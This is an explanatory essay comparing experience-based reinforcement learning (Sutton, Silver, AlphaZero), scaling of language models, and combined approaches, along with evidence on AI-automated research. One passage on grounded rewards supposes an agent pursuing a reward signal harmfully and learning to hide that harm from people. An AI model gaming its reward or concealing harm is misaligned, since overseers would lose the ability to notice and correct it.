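*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) tested part of the cycle on a very small scale, in a simulated world of 72 squares with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal in the far room and lost 1 for each step through a grey area between the start and the hallway. One option took the shortest path to the hallway, through the grey area, while the other took the penalties into account and went around it. The agent wandered at random for 50,000 steps to learn what its actions and the second option led to, and then planned a route to the goal.

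Compared with using single steps alone, planning was much faster with the option that avoided the penalties but slower with the shortest-path option. An agent that sets itself the wrong subtasks could therefore be worse off than one that sets none. In this experiment, though, the researchers gave the agent one feature for each square and chose reaching the hallway as its subtask, so they tested the last steps of the cycle without the first.

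Sutton acknowledged two unsolved problems in his MIT lecture, according to The Tech. The first is how to make new features out of existing ones. The second is reliable continual learning. Neural networks that keep training tend to forget old skills or lose the ability to learn new ones, and he gave this as the main reason he could not yet show large-scale examples of Oak. He also told Patel that the field has hardly any automatic methods for ensuring that what an agent learns in one situation carries over well to others. He thinks that when a system does generalise well, it is usually because researchers kept adjusting it until it did.

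As part of his planned remedy, Oak would give every weight in the network its own step size and learn what each should be, whereas a person chose the step size of 0.1 in the worked example above. Most step sizes would become tiny, so learning something new would change a few weights quickly and leave the rest almost untouched.

The missing pieces matter because the features determine which subtasks, options and models the agent can have. As long as people have to choose the features, they still decide what the agent can think about.

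### AlphaZero

The strongest evidence for learning without human data comes from DeepMind's AlphaZero. "A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play" (Silver et al., 2018) describes how AlphaZero taught itself all three games.

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, together with an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network's weights were random at the start of training, so the program played randomly at first. Before each move, it explored 800 possible continuations, focusing mostly on moves that looked promising. This search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. The program played both sides until the game ended, then adjusted the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates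 closer to the actual result. As the network improved, so did the search, which produced better games for the network to learn from.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a champion program that evaluated positions with methods people had refined over many years. In a match of 1,000 games it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. At shogi it won 91 per cent of its games against the champion program Elmo. At Go it won 61 per cent against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that had also learned without human games.

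Go also allows a more direct test of whether human data helps. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned from records of human games. In "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" (2017), Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, beat that version 100 games to 0. Because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, they trained another network of the same design on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves but lost to AlphaGo Zero. They did not let it go on to learn from its own games, so the comparison shows that experience beat imitation, but not whether starting from human games would have helped or hurt in the long run.

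Sutton, a chess player, admires how patiently AlphaZero sacrifices pieces for a better position. He told Patel that AlphaZero used temporal-difference learning, but according to the 2018 paper, its estimates were trained on the final result of each game. Its success is therefore evidence for learning from experience in general rather than for that method.

Board games suit this approach unusually well. Because the rules are known, the search can work out exactly what each move leads to without a learned world model. Practice games require only computation, and mistakes do no damage. Every game ends with an indisputable result. In self-play, the opponent is also always at the right level, because it improves at the same rate as the learner.

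A later DeepMind program, MuZero, did without one of these advantages by learning its own model of each game. This partly contradicts Sutton's remark to Sequoia Capital that the field has no examples of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. Javed, his co-founder, immediately narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the agent has discovered itself, and MuZero's model does look ahead only one move at a time. MuZero still practised in simulators with clear scores, and it needed separate training for each game. On the separate training, Sutton replied to Patel that MuZero's makers had not been trying to build one agent for all the games. He thinks of chess and video games as different situations within one agent's life.

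### Rewards outside games

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that games were a special case. They list successes in poker, StarCraft II, Gran Turismo and other simulated tasks, but say the agents "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems where it is unclear what to reward. Human data was attractive because it covered a huge range of tasks. They think the field gained breadth by using it but gave up AlphaZero's ability to discover new knowledge.

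They want to regain that ability through what they call grounded rewards, which are signals from the consequences of an action. Developers of LLMs have often used human raters, who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A rater might approve a cake recipe after reading it, whereas a grounded reward would come from someone who had baked and eaten the cake. The difference matters most when the agent has a better idea than the rater, who may mark it down for being unfamiliar.

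The world offers many such signals, including exam results, energy use, sales and heart rate, but few match exactly what people want. A user who asks to get fitter does not want the lowest possible heart rate. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest using a second neural network to combine several signals into one reward, and continually adjusting the combination according to how satisfied the user is. If the agent started to pursue a signal in a harmful way, people would complain and the reward would change. They grant that this is not guaranteed to work. It would work only if people noticed the harm in time and the agent did not learn to hide it.

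Grounded rewards also arrive slowly. A drug trial, for example, takes far longer than the seconds AlphaZero needed to play a game of chess. Silver and Sutton present this delay as a possible safety benefit, since it may limit how fast such systems improve, but it is also a serious handicap for an agent that is supposed to learn everything from such rewards.

### A world too big to learn in advance

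Some developers hope to use synthetic data, which programs generate, to get around the slowness of the real world and the limited supply of human text. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "a big mistake" because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which says that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds cannot hold complete models of each other. Every agent therefore has to use rough approximations, and it does best if it keeps adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

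Javed gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, because their way of walking depended on that sense. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. They were able to replace what they had learned when something that had been true all their lives stopped being true.

Sutton objects that a program that generates synthetic data can only describe a small world. It will leave out the wear in a particular robot's motors, or what a particular customer is thinking. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone this way to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, a company would first need experts who knew what the echoes should be like. One of the Sequoia interviewers pointed out that several self-driving car companies had trained their systems mainly in simulation and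 then adapted them to real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they didn't match real roads. He wants agents to build their own simulators, learn in them, and correct them from experience.

His objection to human effort would be much weaker if AI systems could build and check the simulators. Sutton's objection would remain, but it depends on how far the simulation departs from reality. AlphaZero could learn chess entirely from games it generated itself because its simulated chess was identical to the real game. The same is true of formal mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. Sutton himself says that games and mathematics are easier because the rules are known.

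The big world hypothesis is a good argument for continual learning but a much weaker one for starting an agent without human knowledge, and Javed himself does not object to pretraining. If the world is too big for one agent to explore, that is even some reason to start with the records of billions of people who have explored other parts of it. Sutton's alternative is to copy agents. Each human child has to start from the beginning, but a digital agent could pass on everything it has learned to its copies, and he thinks this would matter much more than learning from people. The first agent would still have to learn everything itself.

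### Two companies

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 after leaving Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes a small firm that wants to build algorithms that learn from each moment as it happens, without storing data or revisiting it. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a few light bulbs use.

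Sutton defends the target by arguing that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would then need 20. Javed believes that the right algorithm could already run on less than 2,000 watts, but he and Sutton have yet to develop it. Javed also expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first, and thinks this is why the large laboratories, which have products to protect, will not pursue them.

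Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, also believes in reinforcement learning and has far more money. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round by a European company. It aims to reach superintelligence through trial and error. Four of its six new co-founders had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, which learned to beat top players at StarCraft II. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, has since used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, so the company may try to automate part of its own research.

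Neither BetaKit's report on Oak Lab nor Kahn's on Ineffable Intelligence mentions any published results. The evidence for their approach still comes mainly from the founders' earlier work, and the most impressive evidence comes from games.

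## The case for scaling language models

Sutton and Silver are betting on methods whose main successes so far are in games. Supporters of the scaling route argue from systems that people already use and that improve every few months. Their argument has three premises:

1. To predict human writing well, a network has to model much of what the writers knew.
2. Bigger networks, more data and more computation have improved prediction at a regular rate.
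3. Engineers can close the gaps that remain, and AI models will do a growing share of that engineering.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that intelligence comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the industry's many techniques mostly harness it. The claim about regular returns comes from work by Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, and by a DeepMind team under Jordan Hoffmann. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defends the claim about engineering on the grounds that the company is handing more and more of its AI development to its own models.

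Someone can accept part of the case for scaling and reject the rest. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a well-known defence of learning by prediction, but the publication Transformer quotes him as saying that the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field now needs research again.

### Predicting the next word

An LLM processes the sentence "A cake for four people needs three eggs, so a cake for eight needs six" as a series of tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In pretraining, the network takes the start of the sentence and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Common phrases are enough to predict "people" after "A cake for four". For the last word, common phrases allow "four", "more" and "six", and only a network that can double three has a good basis for giving "six" the highest probability.

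The training program scores each guess with a number called the loss. If the network gave the correct token a probability *p*, then

loss = −ln *p*

If the model assigns "six" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and if it assigns 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of "six", of every other token in the sentence, and of trillions of tokens in other texts. The pretraining loss is the average loss over all these tokens.

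Training a network to predict text can also teach it arithmetic. The text contains too many different sums to memorise, so weights that calculate the answers get a lower loss than weights that only recall them. Sutskever made the same point in 2023 with the example of a detective novel that breaks off on its last page, just before the detective names the culprit, so that a reader has to understand the plot to predict the name.

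The example shows that prediction can require understanding, but not that a network will acquire it. Most tokens are much easier to predict than the culprit's name. A network could reach a fairly low loss by learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases, and still get the culprit wrong in nearly every novel. Supporters therefore need evidence that the loss keeps falling after the network has learned these easier patterns, and that its abilities improve as the loss falls.

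### The scaling law

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls predictably as networks grow. Developers responded by building much larger networks, but trained most of them on about the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested whether this was the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula to the results:

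*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's next words are never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

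For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data term is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 plus these two terms, or 1.937 if the terms are not rounded first. With ten times the weights and ten times the tokens, the predicted loss falls to 1.814.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI later found that these constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the errors worse. The refit gives *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

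| Constants | Weights | Tokens | *E* | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Published | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.690 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| Refit | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Refit | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computation. This cuts the part of the loss that training can remove by about half under either set of constants, and each further halving takes about another hundredfold increase in computation. The two fits differ on how much of that loss remains. The smaller model's loss is 0.247 above the floor under the published constants but only 0.157 under the refit.

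Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by building the smaller of these models, Chinchilla. It used as much computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the weights and was trained on more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted this before building the model, and the result changed how companies divided their budgets.

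Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Companies that expect heavy use often train a smaller model for much longer, because it is cheaper to run.

Tests in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) show that the formula describes the data it was fitted to well, but that its predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the fitted models and the predicted ones widens. So regular returns over the observed range don't guarantee the same returns for a model a thousand times larger.

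### What a lower loss means

When loss falls from 1.937 to 1.814, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises only from about 14 to 16 per cent. The same fall can come from a small improvement on every "the" or a large improvement on a few difficult calculations.

Small differences in loss can still accompany large differences in ability. The published formula predicts a loss of about 1.993 for Gopher, only 0.056 above Chinchilla's, and the refit makes the gap even smaller. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula could not have predicted that difference, because it only relates loss to model size and data. Researchers have to find out separately how well a model with a given loss performs on a given task.

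Two models can also have the same loss and very different abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and adds that the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

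OpenAI released its own loss measurements in November 2026. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures are not comparable with the losses in the table because OpenAI measured them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster.

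The machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the data confirm that pretraining has not levelled off. The data are weaker evidence that progress will continue at the new speed. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. If so, part of the steep fall comes from catching up.

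Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss began falling faster than its earlier trend, while two indexes of capability showed no such change. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tentatively explains the gap by suggesting that models differ in how well they use a longer answer. If so, a model that predicts text better may gain less from writing out its reasoning than a weaker one with more practice at it.

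### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Developers provide that practice with reinforcement learning after pretraining. They once relied mostly on human raters but now also use tasks whose results a program can check.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The model writes sixteen different solutions, and a program runs the tests on each. If four pass, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the steps in those four more likely and those in the other twelve less likely. The model then tries another task. If none of the sixteen passes, the model has no successful solution to learn from and learns little. The head start that Patel defended matters here because a model that has read millions of programs will sometimes solve a hard task.

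Models trained this way tend to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token becomes part of their input, so they can build on intermediate results or correct earlier mistakes. To multiply two large numbers, for instance, a model can write the partial products and then add them. Developers can then get better answers by using more computation when the model runs, without enlarging the network.

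LLM agents close other gaps by using tools. The network doesn't have to be perfect at arithmetic if it has learned when to use a calculator.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. This timing is consistent with these methods having contributed to the speedup, although other things changed in those years too.

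The returns from reinforcement learning follow a different curve from those of pretraining. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments for "The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" (2025). They found that the success rate traces an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens towards a ceiling:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*b*)

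Here *R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *R*max the ceiling, *C* the computation used so far, *C*mid the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and *b* the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, with a ceiling of 60 per cent and a *b* of 1. It reaches 40 per cent at *C*mid, and ten times as much computation brings it to about 56 per cent. Another tenfold increase adds less than four percentage points.

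Some changes to the training method raised the highest performance the model could reach, while others mainly helped it get there sooner. The team could predict the result of a run of 100,000 chip-hours from its earlier stages. This supports the claim of regular returns, because a developer can forecast what more computation will achieve. But when the curve flattens, the developer has to find a better method, a stronger starting model or new tasks, so scaling in this sense depends on continued engineering.

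### Models that do AI research

METR measures progress in software by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time skilled people need. Understanding AI reports that METR hired programmers to time the tasks. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took them about eight hours. GPT-2, from 2019, could complete tasks of about two seconds, and GPT-5, from 2025, tasks of about three hours. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that the length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

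Much AI research consists of writing and testing software, so these abilities can speed up the research that produces the next model. How far AI research can accelerate itself depends on how much each new generation of models adds to the speedup. Suppose a laboratory took twelve months to build one generation. If each generation doubled the pace of research, the following ones would take six months, then three. If the pace doubled only once, every later generation would take six months.

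Anthropic's own figures show that AI models are doing a fast-growing share of its research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out the company's ways of tracking that share. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people still supervised the work.

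OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured completed tasks instead. In October its agents finished without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. Completing tasks is closer to a measure of ability than leading projects, because an agent might lead a project badly. Using the agents is also expensive. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000.

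METR studied about eleven weeks of internal data and interviewed staff to examine whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's researchers estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

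Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Globaia's summary of the assessment adds that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers. The models could not yet make highly significant contributions of their own to the most important parts of training.

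Drawing on METR's estimate, all the forecasters in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than have the best people in the world but no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

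The group calculates that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by less, because research also needs chips for experiments, and faster employees don't create more chips. The group's simpler methods mostly extend recent trends and give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Its fuller model, which includes the feedback from automated research, gives February 2027 when adjusted to match the 1.7 figure.

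These dates should be treated with caution, partly because METR's estimate influenced the forecast more than anything else did, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence. The group has also been wrong in both directions. Less than three months before this forecast, the chance of a speed-up this large was below 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75 per cent.

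In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation, that Anthropic may have adopted an improvement OpenAI had made earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's progress did the same in late 2025. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025, but it gives AI most of the credit by October 2026. If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling is a one-time boost, and forecasts that depend on self-reinforcing progress lose much of their support.

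### Whether human text will run out

Critics object that companies can buy more chips but have only one internet's worth of text. The scaling formula shows that a bigger network can make up for a lack of text only up to a point. With 14 trillion tokens and a network of unlimited size, the size term disappears, but the data term of 0.086 (or 0.032 on the refit) remains.

"Will We Run Out of Data?" (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per weight, that would be enough text to train a model with 15 trillion weights, using about 46,000 times as much computation as Chinchilla. The refit formula predicts that such a model's loss would be only about 0.02 above the floor, so developers would already have most of the gain from better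 prediction of ordinary text. The formula is unreliable at that scale, but it suggests that a shortage of text and diminishing returns would arrive at about the same time.

Developers can also get more from the text they have. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text, though further repetition eventually stopped helping. Selecting better text also helps. Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that a model needs fewer tokens per weight when the data are of higher quality. The falling losses of OpenAI's models in 2026 show that the shortage of text had not yet stopped progress, at least for code.

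More importantly, reinforcement learning produces its own data. When a model writes sixteen solutions and a program confirms that four work, those four become training data that no person had to write. In mathematics and software, computation and the number of good tasks are the main limits on this supply. A program cannot so easily check which attempt at a negotiation or a nursing shift was right, and Sutton's objection that generated data describe only a small world applies more strongly there. The data limit is therefore a serious problem for scaling that relies on pretraining alone, but less serious for the approach companies now follow.

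### Whether uneven ability means that scaling has failed

OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A person good at one would probably not be so poor at the other. Some critics consider such gaps a permanent defect. In an interview with Transformer, Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, compared an LLM to a net. He said that more data and more weights make the net denser, but "there are always some small holes in it."

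The gaps show that present models fall short of AGI, but not that the models have stopped improving. Better evidence that scaling had failed would be a kind of task on which success stayed flat for years while developers enlarged their models and trained them on it. OpenAI's overall success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks instead doubled in seven months, although an average can double while a few gaps remain.

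Training also makes some unevenness likely. Models get the most practice on tasks where a program can check the answer, so they should improve faster at mathematics and coding than at work that calls for judgement. But this can't explain all of the unevenness, because a program can also test and time the code that serves models.

Unevenness is a bigger problem for the argument from automated research. If AI did three quarters of the work instantly and people had to do the rest at their old speed, research would go only four times faster. To speed it up further, a laboratory would have to improve the models' weakest skills, which may be the hardest to train.

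Researchers at the leading companies are divided about whether engineering will be enough to reach AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that existing techniques might get there "with some innovation", but put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 per cent. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is more certain that scaling LLMs alone will not produce human-level AI.

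Scaling could still succeed even if AI needs a fundamentally new approach. Transformer mentions speculation that such an approach is needed but that people may not have to be the ones who find it. LLMs might discover the better learning method that Sutton is looking for, and their successors might then work very differently. This possibility makes the scaling route more robust, but it depends on LLMs doing the kind of research for which evidence of their ability is weakest. METR found that models were speeding up well-specified work, and a search for a missing idea cannot be well specified in advance.

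## The case for combining human data with experience

The combined route turns the other two into stages of a single process. Pretraining gives an agent enough ability to act sensibly, and reinforcement learning then extends that ability. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes the best-known argument for this order by comparing pretraining with evolution.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

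People who hope for a single algorithm that learns everything from experience usually cite AlphaZero and animals as evidence that one could exist. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy accepts neither example. He regards Go as a harder version of tic-tac-toe, too simple and closed to tell us much about the real world, and he argues that animals do not start from nothing.

Karpathy's example is a zebra foal, which can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. A reinforcement learner with random weights would begin by twitching its muscles randomly, and a foal that did this could not follow its mother. Most of the skill must already be in the foal's brain, and evolution put it there. Karpathy thinks much of what people call learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and the rest adjusts something that already works.

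An artificial network also has billions of weights to set, and occasional rewards carry too little information to set them all. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet. This brings the network to the point where trial and error can succeed, which is why Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution".

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, from October 2025, Karpathy recalls working at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Without a language model to start from, the agent pressed keys and clicked more or less blindly, and rewards were too rare for it to learn. Developers now start with an LLM when they train agents for the same job.

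A head start can greatly increase how often an agent succeeds. Suppose a task takes twenty correct clicks in a row. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of getting each click right will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, while one with an 80 per cent chance will succeed about once in 87, which is often enough to learn from.

Patel objected that pretraining supplies knowledge, whereas evolution must mostly have supplied a way of learning, because the genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. Karpathy largely agreed, but answered that pretraining also builds the circuits that make in-context learning possible. He suspects that the knowledge does some harm, because models rely on it too much and cope badly with anything unlike the internet. He would like researchers to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems.

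That would bring him closer to Sutton, since human text would then be a means of producing a good learner. But the cognitive core is a research proposal, and it may be hard to separate skill at solving problems from knowledge of their subject matter.

The zebra example shows that an animal needs a good start, but it doesn't show that text is a good start for a machine. Human babies can do far less in their first hour than a foal can, yet they grow up to be the most general learners. Karpathy gives a double-digit percent chance that he is wrong.

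### Whether text can count as prior knowledge

Sutton disagreed with Patel that pretraining provides a head start at all. He said prior knowledge has to be a first guess about some truth, which the learner can later check. He argued that an LLM in conversation has no goal, so no reply is right or wrong, and there is no truth for its training to be a guess about.

Patel replied that a model in pretraining does make predictions and adjusts when they are wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is something for the model to say, not the world's response. If a user reacts unexpectedly, the model's weights stay the same.

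Sutton's objection is a good one against pretraining alone, but it is much weaker when reinforcement learning follows. A model trained on many programs might predict that a certain change will fix a bug. When developers reward the model for passing tests, there is a right answer, and the tests can confirm or refute the prediction. Sutton said in the same conversation that a reinforcement learner can use knowledge that people provide, because reward gives it a way to check that knowledge. So by his own standard, what a model learned from text can be prior knowledge for any task with a clear result.

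### Whether children learn by imitation

Patel thought that children begin by imitating people, for example by trying to copy their mothers' sounds. Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. He added that psychologists recognise prediction and trial and error as basic animal learning processes, but not imitation.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as imitation. A baby who hears "mama" has a target sound, but nobody tells it how to move its tongue, so it has to find the movements by trying. Pretraining, by contrast, gives the model the exact token to produce. Karpathy sides with Sutton on this point. He thinks the closest LLM training gets to what people do is showing a model a worked solution, letting it attempt the problem, and rewarding success.

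Developmental psychologists disagree about whether the youngest infants imitate. In "Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates" (1977), Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 infants through their first nine weeks and found that the infants were just as likely to make these gestures after seeing something else. Meltzoff and others dispute that analysis.

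The evidence is much clearer by 14 months. In "Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants" (2002), György Gergely and colleagues had an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Later, 69 per cent of the infants used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but only 21 per cent did if her hands had been busy holding a blanket around her, and the rest used their hands. The infants seem to have considered why she used her forehead.

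Other animals also learn by example. A young zebra finch memorises the song of an adult male, then practises by trial and error for weeks until its own song matches.

So Sutton may be right about the first weeks of life, but Patel is right about one-year-olds. Both the infant and the finch use an example to direct their practice, which gives some support to combining human data with experience. But they alternate between watching and trying, while LLM developers usually finish nearly all the imitation before the model learns from experience.

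### Squirrels and seal hunters

Patel argued that researchers should want to know what makes people special, since no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Sutton replied that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is a "small veneer on the surface".

Patel drew on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture accumulates. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and no individual could work them all out. Each generation has to copy its elders and can then make small improvements. Sutton accepted this account but still considered such copying a small addition to learning by trial and error and by prediction.

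Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) gives an example that is harder for Sutton to explain. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains chemicals that release cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon remove the poison by scraping, grating, washing and boiling the root over several days. Someone who only boiled it would get rid of the bitter taste and might not fall ill for years, so they would conclude from personal experience that the extra work was useless. Copying the full method works better because it draws on the experience of many people over many lifetimes.

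Experiments with apes partly support both men. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others. These results fit Sutton's view that people share most of their basic abilities with other animals. They also suggest that a fairly small difference in social learning has very large effects once there is a culture to learn from.

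Even if Sutton is right about squirrels, a machine with a squirrel's intelligence would still need human data to learn what people have discovered, unless it rediscovered everything itself. Building such a machine first would only delay the use of human data.

### Project Sid

Robert Yang closed his laboratory at MIT in 2023 to focus on his company, Altera, which set out to build "digital humans". Its main experiment, *Project Sid* (2024), put agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks.

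Each agent has ten modules that run at the same time. One stores memories. Another compares an action's expected result with its actual result, so an agent that tried to pick up wood can notice that it has none. Others set goals, judge how other agents feel, produce speech and carry out skills such as mining. Many of the modules are LLMs with different instructions, while the reflexes use small, fast networks.

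Modules that run separately can contradict each other. If Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, her speech module may produce the reply "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off to explore. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he never received. Yang's team added a top-level controller to prevent this. It receives a filtered selection of information, decides what the agent intends to do, and sends the decision to both speech and action.

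The controller also deals with motives such as boredom. The Transmitter's interview describes a number that rises steadily and drops whenever an LLM judges that something interesting has happened. If the number reaches a set level, the controller receives a message that the agent feels bored, which may lead it to do something new.

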